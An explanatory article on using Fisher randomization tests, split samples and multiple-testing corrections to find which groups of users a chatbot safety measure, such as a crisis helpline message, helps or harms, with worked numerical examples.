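# Randomization tests on split samples for finding which users a chatbot safety measure helps or harms

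## Testing a chatbot safety measure on different groups of users

A safety measure is a change to a chatbot meant to reduce harm, such as a refusal rule or a reminder to take a break. A company can try one out in an A/B test, a randomised online trial in which some users of a live product get the change and others do not. The result is usually the average effect over all users. Subgroup analysis looks for kinds of user whom the measure helps and kinds whom it harms. One tool for this is the randomization test, which the statistician R. A. Fisher proposed in 1935. It compares the observed result with the results the same data would give under other possible random assignments. Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Powerful randomization tests for subgroup analysis*, make the test more powerful by fitting a model of who benefits. They therefore have to split the sample, using one part of the users to fit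 the model and the other for the test.

Suppose a company adds a crisis message to its general-purpose chatbot. A classifier, a small model that scans conversations, looks for signs of distress, and when it finds them the chatbot shows a short text with helpline numbers. To learn whether the message helps, the company flips a coin for each account to decide whether to turn the feature on. The classifier runs for everyone, even where the feature is off, so that the company can compare flagged users who have the feature with flagged users who don't. The outcome is whether a user turns to another person for help (a helpline, a doctor, a friend) within a week of the first flagged conversation.

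Real products come close to this. In December 2025, Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, described a classifier that flags possible suicidal thoughts, and also fiction about suicide, and triggers a banner with helplines. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner then does not reappear for about two hours. Randomly assigning individual chatbot users is also established practice. *MATRI* (2026) describes a live maternal-health assistant whose developers randomly assigned 14,961 users to one version and 15,038 to another.

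The closest study to the invented trial predates today's chatbots. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, randomised users of Koko, a peer-support app with a simple bot. Everyone a classifier flagged saw a list of crisis services. In the treatment group, the bot also asked users how likely they were to use one, and gave reluctant users short answers to common fears, such as that a call would bring the police. Among those who replied to a follow-up some hours later, 48.9% of the treatment group reported using a service, compared with 39.8% of the control group.

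### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Each flagged user has two potential outcomes: what she would do with the message on and what she would do with it off. Statisticians write them $Y_i(1)$ and $Y_i(0)$ for user $i$, with 1 for seeking help and 0 for not seeking it. The effect of the message on her is the difference,

$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0).$$

It equals 1 if the message moves her to seek help she would not otherwise have sought, −1 if it puts her off, and 0 if it makes no difference. Nobody can observe it. The company either gives her the message or withholds it, sees one of the two outcomes and never learns the other. (The notation also assumes that her outcome does not depend on other users' assignments, which can fail on a live product.)

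Average effects are easier to estimate, provided chance decides who gets the message. Peng Ding's textbook, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), includes a simulation of 500 patients and a treatment that makes them worse by about 0.5 on average. When a "perfect doctor" who knows every patient's individual effect treats only those the treatment won't harm, the treated patients' average outcome is 2.17 higher than that of the untreated. When a doctor assigns the treatment by coin flip, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect. A company that lets users switch the crisis message on for themselves could be misled in the same way as by the perfect doctor's results, since users who do so may already be inclined to call someone. If coin flips decide who gets the message, the two groups are alike on average, and the difference in their help-seeking rates estimates the average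 effect.

### An average that hides a harmed group

The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the average effect among users with given characteristics $x$:

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y_i(1) - Y_i(0) \mid X_i = x\,].$$

Suppose the company wants to compare users whom the classifier had flagged in the three months before the trial with users it had not. The message may work differently on people who have not talked about their distress before. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that a teenager opening up for the first time may find a templated helpline referral invalidating and be less willing to try again. They have no trial evidence for this. Even a message that isn't hurtful in itself does harm if it displaces something better, a point that *Evaluating the Impact of Treating the Optimal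 Subgroup* (2016) makes about medical treatments. A stock text may displace a conversation that would have ended with a call to a friend.

The table gives invented figures for 10,000 flagged users, as they would be if the company could see both potential outcomes for each.

| Flagged users | Number | Seek help without the message | Seek help with the message | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
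| Previously flagged | 8,000 | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
| Newly flagged | 2,000 | 30% | 22% | −8 points |
| All | 10,000 | 30% | 33.2% | +3.2 points |

The overall effect is the average of the group effects, weighted by each group's share of users: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−8) = 3.2. The message results in 480 more help-seekers among the previously flagged users and 160 fewer among the newly flagged. A company that looked only at the bottom row would ship the feature to everyone. The overall effect must be positive if the message helps every group on average, but it can also be positive when the message greatly harms a small group.

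### p-values and power

A real trial gives the company samples rather than the figures in the table, and samples vary by chance. The p-value measures how surprising a result would be if chance alone were at work. The American Statistical Association (ASA), in its 2016 statement on p-values, defines it informally as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than the observed value. Suppose the trial includes only 100 newly flagged users, 50 with the message and 50 without it, and 11 of those with the message seek help, compared with 15 of those without. This is the same eight-point drop as in the table. If the message changed nobody's behaviour, chance would still produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 49% of the time, so the p-value is 0.49. With 1,000 users in each group and the same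 drop (220 against 300), the p-value falls below 0.0001. Neither figure is the probability that the message is harmless, although people often read p-values that way.

A common rule is to raise an alarm when the p-value is 0.05 or less, which limits false alarms to one in twenty when there is no effect. A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. If the eight-point drop is real, a trial with 1,000 newly flagged users on each side will detect it about 98 times in 100, and a trial with 50 on each side roughly one time in ten. So the absence of an alarm in a small group is weak evidence of safety. Jaroszewski and colleagues checked whether their intervention worked better or worse for groups defined by suicidal thoughts, past attempts and level of risk. They found no such differences, but said the groups were too small and unbalanced for an adequate test.

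### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A test of whether the message has any effect in a group starts from the sharp null hypothesis that it changes no user's outcome, or $Y_i(1) = Y_i(0)$ for every user in the group. As Zhang and Gao observe, rejecting this hypothesis shows only that the treatment had a nonzero effect on at least one person. If the message leads 50 newly flagged users to contact a helpline and keeps another 50 from doing so, the sharp null is false even though the average effect is zero.

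Whether the message helps the group on average is a separate question from whether it affects anyone. *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* (2015) contrasts Fisher's test of the sharp null hypothesis, that a treatment has no effect on anyone, with Jerzy Neyman's approach, which gives a confidence interval for the average effect. A company deciding whether to ship a feature usually wants to know the average effect. Fisher's test can support a claim about that effect, but only with further argument.

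To find out whether the message affects some groups differently from others, an analyst has to compare the effects themselves, not their p-values, which also depend on group size. Suppose the message produces a rise of six points among both 8,000 previously flagged users and 200 newly flagged users. The p-value would be tiny in the first group and could be 0.45 in the second, because the first group is forty times as large. An analyst who compared the p-values might wrongly conclude that the message works only for previously flagged users. In a trial on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026), the researchers worried that their filter had helped some users and hindered others, leaving no effect in total. They sorted 100,000 participants by how often they had visited, whether they had posted and whether they had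 seen offensive comments in the 30 days before enrolment. They added each grouping to their statistical model in turn and found no strong support for differing effects, though effects could still differ along traits they did not sort by. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, point out that a group with a high risk of a bad outcome need not respond differently to treatment. Newly flagged users could therefore be in more danger than others and still benefit just as much from the message.

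The hardest question is whether the message harms any individual. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, describe a drug given to two groups of patients. It benefits 80% of one group and harms 20%, while in the other it benefits 60% and has no effect on the rest. The CATE is 0.6 in both groups. No trial can distinguish such groups by their outcomes alone, since that would require seeing how the same person fares both with and without the drug. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives an example from A/B testing. If half of users click with either version of a product, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half the users to click and stopped the other half from clicking. Kallus proves that, outside degenerate cases, even unlimited data can only narrow the share harmed to a range.

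Among the newly flagged users in the table, help-seeking falls from 30% to 22%, so the message must deter at least 8% of them from seeking help. It cannot deter more than the 30% who would have sought help without it. Among previously flagged users, the message could harm anywhere from none to 30% of the group, even though its average effect on them is positive.

### Groups fixed in advance and groups found in the data

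Testing several groups raises the chance of a false alarm. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the groups tested. With two independent tests at the 5% level, it is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. The US Food and Drug Administration gives the same figure for drug trials with two outcomes, in guidance quoted by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. With twenty independent tests, the rate is 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the groups, so that with twenty groups, each needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less, but this makes real harm harder to detect in every group.

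That correction works only if the company knows how many groups it has tested, as it does if it wrote down "previously flagged" and "newly flagged" before the trial began. Suppose instead that an analyst searches the finished data by combinations of language, device, hour of day and conversation length, and finds 60 Spanish-speaking night-time users among whom the message seems to have cut help-seeking by twenty points. An ordinary p-value for those 60 people doesn't account for the hundreds of less striking combinations the analyst also tried. Bi and colleagues note that small groups are the worst case, because they are hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance. The finding may still be true, but to check it the company needs users who played no part in the search, either from a new trial or from data the analyst had not touched. Zhang and Gao consider only groups fixed in advance,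 as regulators commonly require for age, race and sex in drug approval trials.

Even a group that the company names in advance is no use if the message affects who belongs to it. For example, the control group has no "users who dismissed the message" because it was never shown one. Jaroszewski and colleagues had a form of this problem. They wanted to know how their intervention worked on people unlikely to use a crisis service, but the bot asked only the treatment group how likely they were to use one, so they could not identify the matching people in the control group.

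These tests have fewer people to work with than the size of a chatbot's audience suggests. About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI figures that the Australian Psychological Society relayed in October 2025. At that rate, the invented company would have to enrol nearly seven million users to find its 10,000 flagged ones in a week. The Koko trial began with 39,450 users. Even before any division into groups, the classifier had flagged only 1,580, and 652 answered the follow-up.

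Many standard tests calculate their error rates using approximations that hold for large samples. These approximations can be badly off when a group has only a few dozen members or when the outcome, such as a suicide attempt, occurs only a few times. A test with finite-sample validity raises false alarms no more often than its stated rate at any sample size, so a company cannot dismiss an alarm from such a group as the result of a poor approximation.

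## How a Fisher randomization test works inside one group

A randomization test is valid at any sample size because it relies only on the rule by which the company randomly assigned the safety measure, with no assumption about how outcomes vary between users. Branson and Bind (2017), in *Randomization-based Inference for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies*, describe three steps. The analyst writes down the probability of every possible assignment, chooses a statistic that reflects the effect, and calculates how often that statistic would be at least as extreme as the observed value if the measure changed no user's outcome.

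### Eight users, worked by hand

Suppose a group contains eight users. The company picks four at random and gives them the safety measure. The outcome is the number of messages expressing distress that each user sends in the following week. The four users with the measure send 0, 1, 1 and 3 such messages, and the other four send 2, 4, 4 and 5.

Under the sharp null for this group, $Y_i(1) = Y_i(0)$ for each of the eight users. Each user's missing outcome then equals the observed one, so the analyst can fill in the table. The filled-in values are in brackets.

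| User | Has the measure | Messages with the measure | Messages without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0 | (0) |
| B | Yes | 1 | (1) |
| C | Yes | 1 | (1) |
| D | Yes | 3 | (3) |
| E | No | (2) | 2 |
| F | No | (4) | 4 |
| G | No | (4) | 4 |
| H | No | (5) | 5 |

If the hypothesis is true, the eight users would have sent these same numbers of messages no matter which four the company picked. Chance decided only which four counts ended up in the treated group.

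A simple statistic is the total for the treated users, 0 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. With four users on each side, ranking the possible choices by this total is the same as ranking them by the difference in means (here 1.25 − 3.75 = −2.5). There are 70 equally likely ways to choose four users from eight, and the analyst calculates the treated total for each. The lowest total is 4, from the users who sent 0, 1, 1 and 2. Only the actual choice gives 5, and the other 68 give 6 or more. Two of the 70 choices have a total of 5 or less, so the one-sided p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

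The analyst has to choose the test's direction before seeing the data. The p-value of 0.03 comes from testing whether the measure reduces distress messages. A company worried about harm would instead count the 69 of 70 assignments with a treated total of 5 or more, and get a p-value of 0.99. A two-sided test counts the four assignments with totals of 5 or less or 15 or more, which gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 5% level.

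The test can't produce a small p-value in much smaller groups. With two users in each arm, there are only six possible assignments, so the p-value can't fall below 1/6, whatever the result.

### Why the false-alarm rate holds at any sample size

Let $\pi(z)$ be the probability that the company's rule produces assignment $z$. Let $T(z)$ be the statistic recomputed for that assignment with the observed outcomes left as they are, and defined so that larger values count against the null (in the example, minus the treated total). If $Z$ is the actual assignment, the p-value is

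$$p(Z) = \sum_{z} \pi(z)\, \mathbf{1}\{T(z) \ge T(Z)\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The p-value is thus the share of possible assignments, weighted by their probabilities, that do at least as well as the real one.

Validity means that under the sharp null $\Pr(p(Z) \le \alpha) \le \alpha$ for every level $\alpha$. The proof is short. Under the sharp null the outcomes are the same for every assignment, so the values $T(z)$ form a fixed list, and the company's randomisation picks one entry from it. Call an assignment alarming if its p-value is $\alpha$ or less. If there are none, the test never raises a false alarm. Otherwise, let $z^*$ be the alarming assignment with the smallest statistic. Every alarming assignment has a statistic of at least $T(z^*)$, so

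$$\Pr(p(Z) \le \alpha) \;\le\; \Pr(T(Z) \ge T(z^*)) \;=\; p(z^*) \;\le\; \alpha.$$

The argument does not depend on the sample size, the shape of the outcome distribution or the choice of statistic. In the eight-user example, exactly two of the 70 assignments raise an alarm at the 5% level, so the actual false-alarm rate is 2.9%. The next possible p-value is 6/70, or 8.6%, so the test cannot have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. This makes it slightly less powerful than a test that could, but the loss shrinks as groups grow.

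### Simulated assignments and the plus-one correction

For 2,000 users, half of them with the measure, the number of possible assignments has about 600 digits. The analyst instead draws $m$ assignments at random from the company's rule, counts the number $b$ whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one, and reports

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

The extra one counts the real assignment, which the analyst in effect adds to the random draws, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) describes. Under the sharp null, the real assignment is one more draw from the same rule. If there are no ties, its statistic is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the ranking, so its chance of being among the top $k$ is $k/(m+1)$.

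Reporting $b/m$ without the correction usually produces too many false alarms, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. At the 5% level, the true false alarm rate is 9.5% with 20 draws and 5.1% with 1,000. The error matters more when there are many tests, because $b/m$ can be exactly zero, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple testing. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 draws each, where about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect.

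A company that tested 200 groups in this way would get at least one p-value of zero in about 18% of trials of a measure that had no effect. With the correction, the smallest possible p-value from 1,000 draws is 1/1,001. If the company divides its 5% significance level equally among the 200 groups, each group needs a p-value of 0.00025 or less, which requires at least 3,999 draws.

### Following the real assignment rule

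The simulated assignments have to come from the rule the company actually used. If it had flipped a coin for each of the eight users instead of picking exactly four, there would be 256 possible assignments, with anywhere from zero to eight users treated. Ten of them would give a difference in means of −2.5 or lower (counting the difference as zero when all or none of the users are treated), so the p-value would be 10/256, or 0.039.

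Randomising by household changes the answer much more. Suppose the eight users live in pairs, and the company assigned the measure to two of the four households. One treated household sent 1 message and the other sent 4, while the untreated households sent 6 and 9. There are only six ways to choose two households from four. The actual assignment has the lowest treated total of the six, so the p-value is 1/6, the smallest this design allows. An analyst who shuffled individual users instead would report a p-value of 0.03, and would get one that low in one trial out of six even if the measure did nothing.

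Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, found a gap of this kind in real data. In an Australian trial, six hospital wards lost their weekend allied health services, one ward a month. The organisers randomised only the order, which had 720 possibilities. Re-drawing that order gave a p-value of 0.083 for an increase in patients' length of stay, but shuffling patients' months of admission or their wards gave p-values that rounded to 0.0000. Those shuffles assume that patients are interchangeable across months and wards, although the wards had different specialties and some illnesses are seasonal.

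The probability of treatment can also differ between users, for example if a company turns a feature on for 10% of accounts in one country and 50% in another. Branson and Bind give an example with ten units whose probabilities of treatment range from 0.1 to 0.9. The p-value is 0.12 under the true probabilities and 0.16 if the analyst treats all assignments as equally likely.

### One group inside a larger trial

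The crisis-message trial covers all flagged users, but the sharp null for newly flagged users does not specify the missing outcomes of previously flagged users. The analyst therefore keeps the previously flagged users' actual assignments fixed and re-draws assignments only among newly flagged users, using the probabilities that the company's rule implies given those fixed assignments.

If the company flipped a separate coin for each account, assignments outside the group carry no information about those inside it, so the analyst flips new coins for the group. Suppose instead that the company gave the message to exactly 5,000 of 10,000 users, and 3,980 of those 5,000 were previously flagged. The other 1,020 recipients must then be among the 2,000 newly flagged users. Every choice of 1,020 from those 2,000 is equally likely, so the analyst shuffles the assignments within the group.

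When assignment is randomised by household, a newly flagged user who lives with a previously flagged one shares that person's assignment. Holding the previously flagged user's assignment fixed therefore fixes the newly flagged user's too, and the household adds nothing to the test. The analyst can avoid this loss by re-drawing assignments for whole households, provided that the statistic uses only outcomes from the group being tested and that one user's outcome does not depend on another's assignment.

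The validity proof also works for tests that hold some assignments fixed. For each possible set of assignments outside the group, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, so the average rate over those sets is also at most $\alpha$. *Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units* (2017) proves a general theorem for tests of this type, with Fisher's original test as a special case.

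### Several groups and Holm's procedure

Dividing the 5% equally among the groups controls the family-wise error rate but is stricter than necessary. Holm's procedure, published in 1979, gives the same guarantee with more power. The analyst sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $\alpha/K$, the next with $\alpha/(K-1)$, and so on up to $\alpha$ itself. The analyst raises an alarm for each group in turn, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

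Suppose a company tests four groups and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.014, 0.029 and 0.20, where 0.029 belongs to the group of eight users.

| p-value | Holm's threshold | Alarm under Holm | Alarm under equal division (0.0125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.014 | 0.0167 | Yes | No |
| 0.029 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | No | No |

To see why the procedure works, suppose the sharp null is true in $k$ of the $K$ groups. All alarms before the first false one are correct, so there are at most $K-k$ of them, and the threshold for the first false alarm is at most $\alpha/k$. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the $k$ groups to have a p-value of $\alpha/k$ or less. The chance of that is at most $k \times \alpha/k = \alpha$, even if the p-values depend on each other.

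The smallest possible p-value for the eight-user group is 1/70, or about 0.014, whatever its users do. This is above the first threshold of 0.0125, so the procedure can flag this group only if it has already flagged another.

### Adjusting outcomes without looking at assignments

Some users would send many distress messages with or without the safety measure, and others would send hardly any. This variation widens the range of results that chance alone can produce, and so hides real effects. The analyst can remove part of it by predicting each user's outcome from characteristics recorded before the trial, such as the number of distress messages in the previous week. The prediction model $\hat\mu(x)$ uses everyone's characteristics and outcomes but ignores who had the measure. The analyst then runs the test on the residuals,

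$$e_i = Y_i - \hat\mu(X_i).$$

User D had the measure and sent three messages, while user E did not have it and sent two. D looks worse off on the raw counts, but if the model predicts five messages for D and one for E, D is two below the prediction and E is one above. If the other treated users are also below their predictions and the other untreated users above theirs, the real assignment becomes the most extreme of the 70, and the p-value falls from 2/70 to 1/70. In larger groups, a model that explains half of the variance in outcomes helps about as much as doubling the number of users.

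This adjustment doesn't require a split sample. Under the sharp null, neither outcomes nor characteristics depend on the assignment, so the analyst would have fitted the same model and obtained the same residuals under any assignment. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Fit CATE Once*, formally require the fitted model to be independent of the assignments, given the characteristics and outcomes. A badly wrong model may reduce the test's power, but it cannot raise the false-alarm rate.

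Zhao and Ding (2020), in *Covariate-adjusted Fisher randomization tests for the average treatment effect*, consider a variation that fits separate models to the treated and untreated users and shuffles the residuals. This test is not exact, because the residuals would have been different under another assignment. Zhao and Ding also show that even the valid adjustment can reduce power, for example when the two arms differ in size and the effect varies with users' characteristics. They recommend a linear regression that includes the assignment, the characteristics and the interactions between them. The analyst refits it for every simulated assignment, which keeps the test exact and takes little computation.

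In the Australian hospital trial, the p-value from the true randomisation fell from 0.083 to 0.004 when Zhang and Zhao used a regression that adjusted for differences between wards.

The test can also re-draw only assignments with the same chance imbalance as the real one. Branson and Bind simulate 100 units, some with a trait that strongly predicts the outcome. In their example, the treated side happened to receive more units with low expected outcomes. The ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.58. When they hold fixed both the total number of treated units and the number treated among those with the trait, the p-value rounds to 0.00.

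All these methods adjust for differences in users' expected outcomes. A model of who benefits could increase the test's power further, but fitting one normally requires the assignments, which is the reason for splitting the sample.

### What a rejection leaves open

Rejecting the sharp null shows only that the measure affected at least one user, but a one-sided test also gives evidence about the direction of the effect on at least one user. Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021) prove in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* that for many common statistics, including the difference in means, the p-value remains valid if the effects vary but none goes in the direction tested. In the example, suppose the measure raised some users' message counts and lowered nobody's. Low totals among treated users would then be even rarer than if the measure had done nothing, so the false-alarm rate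 could only fall. The rejection is therefore evidence that at least one user sent fewer messages because of the measure.

A small p-value is not evidence that the average fell, since other users' counts may have risen, and it does not measure the size of the effect. To study the size, the analyst can test a different sharp hypothesis, such as that the measure lowers every user's count by exactly one. Adding one back to each treated count gives 1, 2, 2 and 4, a total of 9. Ten of the 70 assignments now have a treated total of 9 or less, so the p-value is 0.14. The data are therefore compatible with a reduction of one message per user, even though the observed difference was 2.5. Repeating the test for many effect sizes gives a confidence interval, but the usual interpretation of that interval assumes that the effect is the same for everyone, which fits poorly with a company's search for users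 who respond differently.

### Is the sharp null worth testing?

Critics have long objected that the sharp null is too strong to be interesting. Caughey and colleagues quote Neyman, who in 1935 dismissed it as "uninteresting and academic", and the statistician Andrew Gelman, who argues that a hypothesis of exactly zero effects is almost never worth testing. Few interventions leave every person unaffected, so a company may learn little from rejecting the hypothesis. Some defenders largely accept this and use the test as a first check on whether there is any effect to study.

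The objection matters in practice, because a company that treats the test as a test of the average effect can be badly misled. Suppose it gives a measure to a tenth of its users, and the measure leaves their average time on the chatbot unchanged but triples the standard deviation, because some users stay much longer and others leave. Shuffling mixes the few widely scattered treated outcomes with the many untreated ones, so the shuffled differences in means vary less than the real difference does. By Zhao and Ding's large-sample formulas, a two-sided test at the 5% level would then give a significant result in about a third of trials, even though the average effect is zero.

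A better choice of statistic largely answers the objection. Wu and Ding (2018), in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments*, recommend dividing the difference in means by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_0^2/n_0}},$$

where $\bar Y_1$, $s_1^2$ and $n_1$ are the mean, variance and number of the treated users, and $\bar Y_0$, $s_0^2$ and $n_0$ are those of the untreated. The analyst recomputes the whole ratio for each simulated assignment, which puts the real and shuffled results on the same scale. Wu and Ding prove that the test remains exact for the sharp null at any sample size. In large samples, it also keeps false alarms at or below the stated rate when the average effect is zero but individual effects are not.

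If a company assigns half the users to each side of the trial, the plain difference in means is also valid for the average effect in large samples. The same is true for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a user seeks help, because two groups with the same average must then have the same variance, as Wu and Ding point out.

Statisticians have extended the approach to other designs. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) applies a similar ratio to trials that switch between two versions over time, and proves that the resulting test of the average effect is valid in large samples. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) covers users assigned in clusters. Its tests likewise have finite-sample guarantees for hypotheses about individual users but only large-sample guarantees for averages.

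The reply is therefore weakest for groups with few users or few outcomes, where an exact test is most needed. A company with several thousand newly flagged users can reasonably treat a rejection based on $t$ as evidence about the average effect. If there are only eight users, or a few hundred of whom three or four have the outcome, the test still guarantees its false-alarm rate under the sharp null, but any claim about the average effect relies on an approximation that may be poor.

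## Testing whether effects differ between groups and whether anyone is harmed

As the first section explained, groups can have very different p-values without responding differently, so an analyst has to test the difference between the effects. Suppose a safety measure changes the number of distress messages per user by −4 a month in one group and by −2 in another, and each estimate has a standard error of 1.5. The first effect is 2.7 standard errors from zero (p = 0.008) and the second is 1.3 (p = 0.18). Only the first is significant, but the difference between the effects is 2 messages, with a standard error of

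$$\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 2.1.$$

The difference is therefore only 0.9 standard errors from zero (p = 0.35), which is no evidence that the measure works better in one group than the other.

An analyst who only tests each group separately can also make the opposite mistake of missing a significant difference between groups. With the same standard errors, effects of −2.5 and +2 are both non-significant, but they differ by 4.5 messages, or 2.1 standard errors (p = 0.03).

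These calculations rely on large samples. In an example from *Beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and Miratrix, 2018), one arm had 1,000 people, the other had 30, and outcomes were skewed. A t test meant to have a 1% false-alarm rate had a rate above 10%. With small groups, testing for differences therefore also requires a randomization test.

### The constant-effect null

The sharp null of no effect is a poor starting point for comparing groups, because it is false even if the measure helps everyone equally. A more suitable hypothesis is that the effect is the same for every user:

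$$Y_i(1) - Y_i(0) = \tau \quad \text{for every user } i \text{ and some number } \tau.$$

If the analyst knew $\tau$, they could fill in the table of outcomes and run the test as before. For example, take the eight users from the previous section and suppose the measure prevents exactly two messages per user. User A, who sent no messages with the measure, would have sent two without it, and user E, who sent two without it, would have sent none with it. But the hypothesis doesn't specify $\tau$, so the analyst can't fill in the table. Statisticians call $\tau$ a nuisance parameter because the test depends on it even though it isn't what the analyst wants to know.

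The obvious solution is to use the estimated average effect $\hat\tau$ in place of $\tau$. Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, show that this can fail. Their main statistic is

$$t = \max_y \left|\hat F_0(y) - \hat F_1(y + \hat\tau)\right|,$$

where $\hat F_1(y)$ and $\hat F_0(y)$ are the shares of treated and untreated units with outcomes of $y$ or less. If the effect is constant, the two curves should match after the shift, apart from chance differences. In simulations with 100 units, strongly skewed outcomes and a constant effect, the randomization test that used $\hat\tau$ raised false alarms 15.1% of the time at the 5% level. Looking up the statistic in the standard table for this kind of test was much worse, at 36.2% with 100 units and 44.7% with 1,000.

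### Taking the largest p-value over an interval

Ding and colleagues instead adopt a method that Berger and Boos proposed in 1994. The analyst calculates a confidence interval for $\tau$ that misses the true value with probability at most $\gamma$, for example 0.001. The analyst then runs the randomization test for each value $\tau'$ in the interval, takes the largest p-value and adds $\gamma$:

$$p_\gamma = \max_{\tau' \in CI_\gamma} p(\tau') + \gamma.$$

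This is valid because, if the effect is constant at $\tau$, a false alarm at level $\alpha$ requires either that the interval misses $\tau$ or that the p-value at $\tau$ is at most $\alpha - \gamma$. The first has probability at most $\gamma$ and the second at most $\alpha - \gamma$, so the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$.

The largest p-value over a confidence interval for the effect can be only slightly higher than the p-value at the true effect. In one simulated trial with 200 units and a constant effect of 2, the largest p-value over a 99.9% interval was 0.17, compared with 0.16 at the true effect and 0.09 at the estimated effect.

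The guarantee is exact only if the interval is exact. An analyst can construct an exact interval by testing many values of $\tau$, as in the previous section, but Ding and colleagues used a large-sample approximation. Even so, their test's false-alarm rate was between 1.9% and 5.0% in all eight settings they tried.

They also measured power. Each unit's effect was 1 plus a multiple of its untreated outcome, so a larger multiple means more variation.

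| Units | Normal outcomes, multiple 0.2 | Normal outcomes, multiple 0.5 | Skewed outcomes, multiple 0.2 | Skewed outcomes, multiple 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5% | 23.1% | 7.3% | 19.3% |
| 400 | 24.8% | 93.0% | 19.8% | 70.5% |
| 800 | 52.3% | 100% | 35.1% | 94.1% |

With 100 units, the test missed even the larger variation about four times in five. With the same number of units, a rival method based on repeated subsamples detected it more often when outcomes were normally distributed (39.2%) and less often when they were skewed (5.9%). *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (2025) also takes the largest p-value over possible effect sizes, and reports power competitive with popular alternatives.

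Rejecting a constant effect does not show that two groups differ, because the effect may vary within each group. To test whether the groups account for the variation, the analyst can let each group have its own constant effect and search over all the effects jointly. Ding and colleagues simulated groups of 75 and 375 units with different effects. The test rejected a single constant effect (p < 0.005) but not a constant effect within each group (p = 0.46).

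Ding and colleagues applied the method to a trial of Head Start, the US federal preschool programme, using the vocabulary scores of 3,586 children. Testing whether the effect was the same for every child gave a p-value of 0.033, or 0.005 after adjusting for the children's characteristics. The p-value was still 0.003 when they let the effect differ by age and by whether the child was learning two languages or had started with weak academic skills. The programme's effect therefore varied in ways that these groups did not explain. A company with a similar result would know that its user groups did not account for all the variation in the effect, but the test would not show what else did.

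Individual effects can also vary when group averages are the same, for example if a measure helps half the users in each of two groups and harms the other half by the same amount. Yu (2026), in *A Variance-Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, therefore estimates the variance of the CATE to test directly whether it varies with users' characteristics. This is closer to what a company needs to know when choosing which users get a feature, but the test's guarantee holds only in large samples.

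### Yes-or-no outcomes

Many safety outcomes are yes or no, such as whether a user seeks help, so each user's effect is −1, 0 or 1. If a crisis message raises help-seeking from 30% to 36%, the effect can't be 0.06 for every user. A constant effect must be zero or a change of one for every user. In practice, the constant-effect null is therefore the sharp null of no effect, and rejecting it gives no evidence that effects differ between groups.

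Counts have a milder form of the problem. If the measure prevented three messages for everyone, user E would have sent −1 messages. Ding and colleagues mention a welfare trial in which roughly half the participants had no earnings, so it makes no sense to suppose that the programme changed everyone's earnings by the same amount. Their test is still valid for such data, but its null hypothesis may not be of interest.

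One alternative is to test a hypothesis about proportions, as *Pre-analysis protocol for an observational study on the effects of adolescent sports* (2022) does for health outcomes in early adulthood. Many tables of potential outcomes are compatible with the same difference in proportions, so the analyst has to consider all of them. Calculating an exact p-value for each table and taking the largest gives an exact test.

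This is feasible because users with the same pair of potential outcomes are interchangeable, so only the number of users of each type matters. There are four types: those who would seek help either way, those who never would, those whom the message prompts and those whom it deters. There are about 1.4 million ways to divide 200 users among these types, and the observed data rule out many of them. Caughey and colleagues cite work by Rigdon and Hudgens that uses this interchangeability, and work by Li and Ding that reduces the number of combinations to check.

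Testing every possible average effect in this way gives an exact confidence interval for each group. To compare two groups, the analyst can calculate a 97.5% interval for each and conclude that the average effects differ if the intervals do not overlap. If the average effects were equal, two intervals that did not overlap could not both contain the true value, and the chance that at least one misses it is at most 5%. But this method has much less power than the ordinary large-sample test. When both estimates have the same standard error, they must be about 4.5 standard errors apart to show a difference, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary test.

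| Method for yes-or-no outcomes | What a rejection shows | Exact at any sample size? |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test in one group | The measure affected at least one user in the group | Yes |
| Mantel–Haenszel test across groups | The measure affected at least one user in some group | Yes, if the analyst uses the real assignment probabilities |
| Exact intervals that do not overlap | The average effects differ | Yes |
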